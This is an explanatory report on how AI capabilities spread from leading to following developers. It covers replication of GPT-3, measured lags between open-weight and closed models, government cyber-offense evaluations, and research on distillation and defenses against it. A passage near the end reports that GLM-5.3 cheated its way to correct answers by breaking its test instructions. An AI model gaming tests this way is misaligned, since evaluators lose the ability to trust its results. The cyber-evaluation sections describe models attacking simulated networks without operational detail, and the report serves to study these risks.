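Megatron-LM is part of what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade. A developer keeps its main model closed, but other people publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, and each of these removes some of the work of reproducing the closed model. In this case, the cascade required no leaks or theft. Nvidia based Megatron on GPT-2, an earlier model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. In 2021 Nvidia and its collaborators published a way to extend the code to thousands of chips, which filled a gap OpenAI had left by keeping its training software private. Meta trained OPT-175B partly on the Pile, a large collection of text that EleutherAI had assembled for its own models.

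Cottier scored the parts of the cascade from 1 to 5 by how much they had sped up copying. Open tools scored 5, the gradual accumulation of published methods 4, and smaller models and datasets 3 each. A smaller model shows exactly how a design works, but a developer usually still has to train the large model from scratch.

He also estimated how much access to particular resources helps a replicator. Open code for training GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI about two months and Meta about two weeks. A ready dataset would have saved EleutherAI about four more weeks. OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how far each step shifts the weights. Having them saves a replicator perhaps 8 percent of its total compute by reducing the number of trial runs. With costs falling 2.7-fold a year, keeping the hyperparameters secret would have delayed a copier with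 a fixed budget by about a month.

These delays are small compared with a lag of two years, and they would have hurt the weakest replicators most. Withholding tools and datasets would therefore slow volunteers and universities more than large companies. It might still be worthwhile for a particularly dangerous model, if amateurs are the main worry. But it would also hinder researchers who use the same tools and have no interest in copying anything.

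### Keeping quiet

A developer can also delay announcing its success. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. He assumes each company needed about three months to write up its results, and counts the remaining time before publication as delay. Both companies seem to have waited partly to keep a powerful model from spreading. He believes the delays slowed others significantly but does not estimate by how much.

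Cottier also estimates that GPT-3 appeared about 11 months before people in the field would have expected a model of its size, judging by the trend in training compute and one researcher's opinion. His best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. If so, even complete silence from OpenAI would probably have delayed those two labs by about half a year before one of them found the same thing. A company that stays silent also risks letting a rival publish first and take the credit, which worried some people at OpenAI.

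News of a success can matter so much because it raises other laboratories' estimates of their own chances. Suppose a laboratory thinks a $12 million training run has a 10 percent chance of producing a model worth $60 million. The expected return is $6 million, so the laboratory doesn't train the model. Then a competitor announces that the approach works, and the laboratory raises its estimate to 80 percent. The expected return is now $48 million and the laboratory goes ahead, although the run costs the same and the announcement may have contained no technical details.

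DeepMind, the fastest to follow GPT-3, had started before GPT-3 came out. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that his team began enlarging its language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, though he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google, which had focused less on large language models, took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with a model called PaLM. Both companies had plenty of chips, so the difference in their speed reflects their priorities more than cost.

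### AlphaFold 2 and o1

A replicator who knows that something works also knows where to look. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, did extraordinarily well in the CASP14 competition. Within seven months, a small academic team had come fairly close to reproducing it with RoseTTAFold. The team knew only the outline of the method, which was a network that compares the sequences of related proteins and predicts a structure directly from them. DeepMind did not publish the exact architecture or how it had trained the network until the day the team's own paper came out.

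An outline like that can rule out most of the designs that would fail. If six designs seem plausible, only one works, and each takes two months to test, a team needs seven months on average to find the right one. If a rival's announcement narrows the choice to two, the average falls to three months.

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. Epoch AI estimates its average score on the competition's proteins at about 80 percent, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. It may have used about half the training compute, on 64 of the older V100 chips for four weeks. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, which is far above the lowest estimates for AlphaFold but only a hundredth of GPT-3's total. Compute was not a great obstacle for the academics, and evidently neither was expertise. Whether a ten-point gap offers any protection depends on the use.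 The weaker program may be good enough for a biologist who wants a first idea of a protein's shape.

OpenAI's o1, a more recent case, was the first "reasoning model", a language model that learns through trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Several laboratories had their own within months, including DeepSeek, a Chinese company that American rivals suspect of training on their models' outputs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's model, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and offers 4 × 10²⁵ as a "speculative guesstimate" for o1. For o1, it assumes that OpenAI started from its earlier model GPT-4o and that the extra training added little to the total. The apparent tenfold reduction could easily be off by several times, and part of it comes from DeepSeek's more efficient base model rather than from copying o1.

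Epoch AI also repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the technique within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. That is possible for a company with its own strong models and plenty of chips. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the lag between the finished models would be longer, as with GPT-3 and Gopher.

### How much an idea is worth

Sharing ideas between laboratories does not necessarily help followers catch up, because leaders learn from followers too, and more easily if the followers publish their models. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. One economic study it cites found that when companies working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10 percent, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. That is a substantial benefit, but market value is a poor proxy for model quality,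 so the finding can't settle whether borrowed ideas could offset such a gap in compute.

The followers' compute budgets are better evidence of how much they can copy. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Most of those experiments would be unnecessary if they could simply take over finished methods from the leaders. Even a follower that knew exactly how a new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would make further progress in that time.

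Secrecy and chip shortages therefore slow followers in different ways. Secrecy delays a follower in learning what to build. A shortage of chips limits how many failed attempts the follower can make and how large its final model can be.

### Building a model and running it

Cottier also compared the cost of building a model like GPT-3 with the cost of using it. He defined the "largest viable deployment" as the highest-volume use that someone could already manage and would find worth the cost. One of his scenarios is a disinformation campaign that produces as much text as 1 percent of Twitter for a year, which would take about $160,000 of computing with BLOOM. Another is an assistant that makes a million programmers slightly more productive, at about $2 million a year. After adjusting for industry claims that running models costs more than training them, he estimated that the largest viable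 deployment would cost $2.6 million. That is 20 percent of the $13 million he estimated for developing a GPT-3 replica, with a range of 10 to 68 percent.

He concluded that measures to limit the spread of AI models should focus on development, where the compute and talent barriers are higher. The developer also holds the model first and can decide to keep it private.

Cottier soon gave up the 20 percent figure. In February 2023 he wrote that he had greatly underestimated how widely companies would deploy language models, and that running the most successful ones takes much more compute in total than developing them. Facebook, for instance, had reported using about 70 percent of its AI power capacity to run models. He still kept his conclusion, because a developer has to pay for training in advance and gets nothing from a half-finished training run, whereas a company can start a service small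 and expand it as customers pay.

That argument is sound, and it is even stronger for misuse, because someone who wants to cause harm rarely needs a service with a million users. The disinformation campaign would cost about 1 percent as much as developing the model, and Cottier estimated that renting enough hardware to run BLOOM for a day cost $240. Only the cost of development is an obstacle for such a person, so measures at that stage have to take effect before anybody releases the weights.

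The conclusion also depends on development being expensive. Image generators were fairly cheap to develop from the start. The Decoder reports that Stable Diffusion, an open competitor to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, cost around $600,000 to train and runs on a reasonably good home graphics card. Many companies can afford to train a model at that price. If Cottier had studied DALL-E 2 instead of GPT-3, he would probably have found a shorter lag and been less confident that compute is a barrier.

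### Which findings have lasted

The nine models are a small sample, which excludes anyone who copied GPT-3 in secret. They were also not independent, since their developers used the same tools, read the same papers and sometimes hired the same people. Still, they show that a few academics can nearly match a famous result without knowing its details, and that a team of 11 can rebuild a model that took 25 people to develop. We can't tell from these cases how long the same teams would have needed if OpenAI had published less or chips had cost more. Cottier's answers to such questions are one careful researcher's judgments, and his ranges reflect his uncertainty.

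The ranking of obstacles has held up best. In 2026, Epoch AI still considered compute the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, though Cottier commented on a draft of that analysis, so the agreement is not entirely independent. Expertise also remains scarce. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

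Cottier was 70 percent confident that the leading developers would publish less, and OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 soon supported his prediction. Google has also kept its large Gemini models closed. Cottier was equally confident that at least one developer would stay within a year of the leaders and deliberately spread its models until about the end of 2027. That also looks right so far, although the developers doing so have changed. His example was Meta, but by April 2026 it reportedly planned to keep its next generation of models closed at first and perhaps offer open versions later. Chinese companies have largely replaced Meta as the developers of open models near the frontier. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released the weights of R1.

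His choice of routes has held up less well. He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered so far, and he knew of no case of anyone stealing a model like GPT-3 or copying one by training on its answers (distillation). He did expect the temptation to steal models to grow. Within months the weights of Meta's LLaMA were circulating online, and by September 2026 US security agencies were also warning about distillation.

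## Measurements of how far followers lag

So few developers followed GPT-3 that Cottier had to reconstruct what each of them did from papers and interviews. Far more developers release models now, and researchers can measure the lag by giving the same tests to leading and following developers' models. They take a follower's score, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. The followers in most of these studies are open-weight models, which anyone can test and which cannot be recalled after release.

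The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.6 on an index that Epoch AI maintains. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, was the first model to reach Kimi K2.6's score, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

The lag looks longer when it is measured from the date the leader reached a given score. GPT-5 brought closed models to a score of 150 on August 7, 2025, and Kimi K2.6 appears to have been the first open-weight model to pass that score, more than eight months later. Both ways of counting are correct, and they differ because closed models hardly improved between August and November and then jumped. A follower only slightly better than GPT-5 is therefore matched with a later, higher-scoring closed model and counted as five months behind.

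The lag also depends on the day it is measured. An open-weight model is closest to the frontier on the day it comes out, and the lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If developers release a better one every three months, and each is four months behind at release, the lag rises from four months to seven between releases and averages five and a half, but a study that measures only on release days will find a lag of four.

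### General ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, so researchers can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since January 2023. It repeated the measurement for January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months, or 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

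For the newer figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat a closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and when Epoch AI instead required them to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six.

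Because the choice of rule changes the result by more than the one-month difference between the two studies, that difference is weak evidence that followers are falling behind. A rough check supports a lag of four to six months. The best closed score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 174 in November 2026, a record that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes five months.

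Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. This average is longer than the lag between open-weight and closed models, partly because some of the best early open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, were American.

Other tests produce different estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, and puts the recent lag at only 2 to 3.5 months. But open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The furniture test has only 60 photographs, but it covers a skill that developers probably train for less than mathematics or coding.

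### Public and private tests

The longest general lag comes from Ihle's (2026) analysis of 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available.

Ihle set a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. The analysis contains about 110 of these lags. Because it measures forward from the closed model's crossing, it would tend to give longer lags than Epoch AI's method even on identical data.

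That doesn't explain the difference between public and private tests, since Ihle used the same method for both. The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models prepare more for public benchmarks. Their training data may include some test questions, or they may keep adjusting a model until its scores on those tests improve. Suppose the best closed models gain two points a month on a public test, and preparation raises a follower's score eight points above what its general ability would produce. The follower will then look four months closer to the frontier than it is.

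Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and offers the same explanation. The AI newsletter Interconnects presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones, but calls it naive to think this is the only reason they seem close.

Part of the difference may come from the testing. People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service and instead use another company's copy of the model, which may perform slightly worse if that company made mistakes setting it up. Some "private" tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, which could have raised closed models' scores and lengthened the apparent lag. All three benchmarks that Ihle classed as reasoning tests are private, so it is hard to separate the effect of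 secrecy from that of subject matter. The true lag is probably longer than public tests suggest, but not necessarily twice as long.

The direction of the trend is even less certain. Ihle found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that it peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 only matched a closed model of that age, and has shrunk since. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and made up much of the lag, so the direction of the trend depends on which of the two releases it is measured from. Neither trend is therefore a good guide to the future.

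### Cyberattacks

An average over many skills can hide how models perform on a dangerous one. In July 2026, AISI published a comparison limited to cyberattacks, for which it tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

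AISI used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost per task, open-weight | Cost per task, closed |
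|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The costs cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, and they use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

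AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model when it was released.

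AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the long attack.

A less capable follower may still appeal to attackers because it is much cheaper. A full-length attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the attack requires a step the model can't do.

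AISI warned against applying its cyber results to other skills. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on both biology and cyber tasks.

### Kimi K3 and the distillation theory

In the same month, the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for those American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. Because Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere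 from under 1 percent to over 40 percent.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Its 41 vulnerabilities are in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns credit for intermediate stages, such as reproducing a crash. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models reached this stage on an average of 20 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

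The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so its models' answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little about building attacks. A model trained on those answers could do well on general benchmarks but poorly on ExploitBench. The institutes switched off such filters on the American models, so their tests measured skills that a copier could hardly have learned from the public service.

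The theory is plausible, but neither institute proposed it, and the results can be explained without it. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 came out three months later, so if followers are usually 4 to 7 months behind, it should have trailed those models however Moonshot trained it. A better test would compare several suspected copies on subjects that the filters block and subjects they allow.

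### Results since July

Followers soon did better at hacking. In late September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's new open-weight model could build complete attacks on its own, as could Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so their comparison deserves some caution.

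Epoch AI's measurement is close to theirs. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of the ECI limited to cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, in April). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. The lag of 6 to 7 months is counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 was already available in mid-September, so its lag at release was at least a month shorter. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

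The newest measurement, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026), reports results on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the earlier ones. Claude Mythos 5 represents the closed frontier of June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about four months later, and its weights in November, about five months later. AISI concluded that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July. If Anthropic's filters did keep Moonshot from copying hacking skills, they did not delay Moonshot for long.

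### What a lag leaves out

All these measurements start from a closed model that outsiders can test, which its developer may have finished months before release. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their best models, so its figures may understate the true gap. According to AISI, even Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. But a secret model gives defenders outside the company no time to prepare, so the lag measured from first access may be more useful to them.

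Researchers can also measure a lag only after followers have matched a capability. In July 2026, nobody could calculate the lag for arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, because neither open-weight model had achieved it even once. Average lags therefore leave out the capabilities that are hardest to copy until someone copies them.

Weak elicitation makes followers look less capable than they are. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example with better instructions and tools. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A serious attacker could spend weeks on elicitation and could also fine-tune the weights.

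A model may even score low because its developer deliberately weakened it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before release. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so Moonshot could perhaps have released a more dangerous model.

In other cases a score overstates what a model can do. The security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes separate tests in which the model broke its instructions. A correct answer reached by cheating is poor evidence of the skill the test is meant to measure. The cheating is also little reassurance about the model's potential for misuse, because real attackers don't have to follow a test's rules.

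Open-weight models trail closed models by more on ordinary work than on most benchmarks. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data tools and short research reports. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with those. Eleven tasks are too few to calculate a lag, but the results support the complaint in Interconnects that a single composite score hides many weaknesses.

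These errors do not fully cancel out, and the best figure depends on its use. Someone protecting a computer network should assume a lag of about four months, because a follower needs only the one dangerous skill and attackers will work hard to bring it out. For general ability, the 8 to 10 months measured on private benchmarks may be closer to what users would notice.

### From data centers to home computers

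Some models with published weights are so large that most people can use them only if somebody with a data center runs them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is in the "3-trillion-parameter" class, meaning that it has about 3 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, or about 47 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B would fit on one good gaming card, since its 31 billion weights would take up about 16 gigabytes at half a byte each.

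This lag determines how long a capability depends on a host. While a model needs a data center, the company running it can keep records, refuse requests or close an account, and a government can order it to do so. Once an equally capable model can run on a home computer, a user needs a host only to download the file and can then run it offline. If open weights arrive after four months and a home version after twelve, rules for companies that run models can still reach most users during the eight months in between.

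The eight months are a rough guide, because the two figures come from different studies and "a year or less" may mean much less. The home-computer finding is also more than a year old, and preparation for tests may raise small models' scores more than large models'. A determined attacker can shorten the period by renting a few powerful machines and running the model privately, and the company that owns the machines may not know what they are running. Image generators had almost no such period, because Stable Diffusion ran on a home graphics card from the start.

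## Experiments on copying outputs and protecting released weights

Recent open-weight models have trailed the frontier by less than expected from their developers' computing budgets, and distillation is one likely reason. Researchers can test how much it helps by training the same model with and without a stronger model's outputs. They can also test ways for a developer to protect a model, both while it is available only through an API and after its weights are public.

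### How distillation works

A copier fine-tunes its own model, the student, on prompts paired with the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. The answers include the teacher's reasoning if it is visible. If *x* is a prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training minimizes

−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …],

where *p* is the probability that the student would write each token. The total shrinks as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

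Epoch AI notes that distillation originally meant training a student model on the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. API customers usually see only the text, so a copier learns which word the teacher chose at each step but not how likely the alternatives were.

After distillation, a capable copier probably continues with reinforcement learning. The student model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works only if the student succeeds at least occasionally. If it solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success in a batch of 16 is 1.6 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁶), so there will rarely be a success to reinforce. If distillation first raises the success rate to one in 50, the chance rises to 28 percent.

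In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained on math. Distillation did more to increase the number of problems a student model could solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to improve its accuracy on a single attempt. Students trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning were the most accurate.

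### Style without knowledge

Early copies looked more capable than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. They did not have to query OpenAI's service for their main dataset, because people had already posted tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers online.

About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the best copy's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the copies did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

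The copies' style had impressed the crowd workers. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the copy trained on the most data and 83 percent for ChatGPT itself when asked again. The copies also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, whether or not they were right.

Copying ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than copying it broadly. The larger LLaMA model answered 20 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, and ChatGPT answered 31 percent. Training on the broad collection of conversations reduced LLaMA's score to 15 percent. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test raised it to 27 percent, closing almost two-thirds of the original gap with ChatGPT.

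Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. They advised open developers to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. They did not try reinforcement learning and acknowledged that more advanced methods might change the result.

### What reasoning traces added

By 2025, open base models were much stronger, and some teacher models output their reasoning step by step. These reasoning traces give a student model a method as well as an answer.

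In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed that a good base model needs few reasoning traces for fine-tuning. They gathered 59,029 questions, recorded how one of Google's Gemini models reasoned about each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the selected questions and their traces. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

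On the 2024 AIME, a 30-question high school math competition, the student model answered 15 questions correctly, up from 8. It answered 17 correctly when the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering. Gemini got 18. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the student model's score rose from 49 to 60 percent.

An automatic grader judged only 54 percent of the 1,000 solutions to be correct, so the student model seems to have learned more from Gemini's reasoning than from its answers. Training on all 59,029 traces brought no substantial further gain, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave much worse results. The copying still required far more than 1,000 queries, because the team had queried Gemini about every question before choosing which traces to use.

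DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, on a larger scale. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned six open-weight models on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and used no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two math tests (AIME and MATH-500), a science test (GPQA) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
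|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, not distilled from R1 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

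The smallest student model, small enough to run on a phone, beat GPT-4o on both math tests. On the science test it scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Copying a way of reasoning evidently helps a small model far more in math than in subjects that also require knowing many facts.

DeepSeek also tested whether a student could do as well without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The model got 47 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled version, and also scored lower on the other three tests.

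Javaheri and colleagues found the opposite, that reinforcement learning alone beat distillation in almost every case. The difference probably comes from the teachers. DeepSeek's students learned from a model with 671 billion weights, while most of Javaheri's learned from one with 14 billion that had been trained on the same questions. Distillation helps a follower most when it is far behind its teacher.

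### How much compute copying saves

Epoch AI calculates that R1's 800,000 samples had about 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion in total. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 75 times as much text. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a copier could buy 4 billion tokens for $40,000. DeepSeek, which had its own teacher model, reports spending about $10,000 on computing to create its fine-tuning data.

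Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, and for a narrow skill by more. On the science test, the distilled Qwen models matched models that had used several times as much compute in their first stage of training. On MATH, the reduction was a hundredfold or more. Epoch AI finds such a large difference between two tests suspicious and looks for evidence covering more skills.

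That evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements contributed, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger models, plausibly have several times fewer weights, yet people comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time.

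Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage. Small distilled models lose abilities, as DeepSeek's table shows, and may be tuned to particular benchmarks. The leading companies can also reserve their best models for selected customers. A follower that wants a model to reason well in many settings still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, and the chips and practice problems to do it.

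According to the delay formula from the economic models, a perfect defense that removed a threefold saving from distillation would delay copiers by about five months if copying costs fall 15-fold a year, and by about nine months if they fall 4.5-fold. The delay would be longer for someone copying one narrow skill, because distillation saves them more.

### Making outputs less useful to copiers

The simplest defense is to hide the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers a summary of what their reasoning models did, followed by the full answer. Customers cannot check every step, but the answer is no worse.

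Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries of a model's reasoning protect against copying much less than they seem to. They compared student models trained on full reasoning traces with students trained on material derived from the summaries and answers. In a test with open models, the second group did worse on hard math problems right after distillation, but the difference had almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. The researchers got similar results using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The students only needed to learn enough from distillation to start solving harder problems, and could then improve through reinforcement learning.

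These students had at most 3 billion weights and were tested only on math, and the teachers were not the companies' best models. A large developer copying programming skills might lose more when the reasoning is hidden. But such a developer would almost certainly also use reinforcement learning, so tests that stop after distillation will overstate how well a defense works.

A more ambitious approach alters the text so that it misleads a student while still helping a reader. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this as the teacher chooses each token. In simplified form, the chance of choosing a token is proportional to

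*p* × *e*^(*λh*),

where *p* is the teacher's normal probability for the token, *h* estimates how much the token would harm a student trained on it, and *λ* sets the strength of the defense. Suppose the teacher would normally choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and only the second is harmful to a student, with *h* = 1. If *λ* is 0.5, the chance of choosing the second token rises from 40 to 52 percent. Over thousands of tokens, such small changes add up.

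They also make the teacher worse. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report that, at moderate strengths, the method lowers a student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by about 20 percent, a loss that would leave few customers willing to pay for the teacher.

Even that trade-off assumes a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues found that, at the weaker settings, a copier who sent twice as many queries recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. They argue that a fair test should allow this, because honest customers who get a bad answer will also ask again.

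Honest customers may be worse off than copiers. A copier can use math problems with known solutions and throw away the wrong answers, which a customer who doesn't already know the answer can't do.

Javaheri and colleagues tested the same defense at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. After reinforcement learning, students trained under the two weaker settings did almost as well as students of an undefended teacher. Only the strongest setting still held students back, but it weakened the teacher so much that it was hardly worth copying or using.

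Antidistillation defenses can also harm users in some ways that accuracy scores don't measure. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling can make a model switch languages in the middle of its reasoning or insert meaningless fragments, sometimes while still reaching the right answer. It proposes a version that produces cleaner text. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) instead proposes rewriting the reasoning after the teacher model has produced it. Libon and colleagues note that researchers have tested nearly all such defenses, including trace rewriting, only against passive copiers, so the reported successes are weak evidence that the defenses would stop determined copiers.

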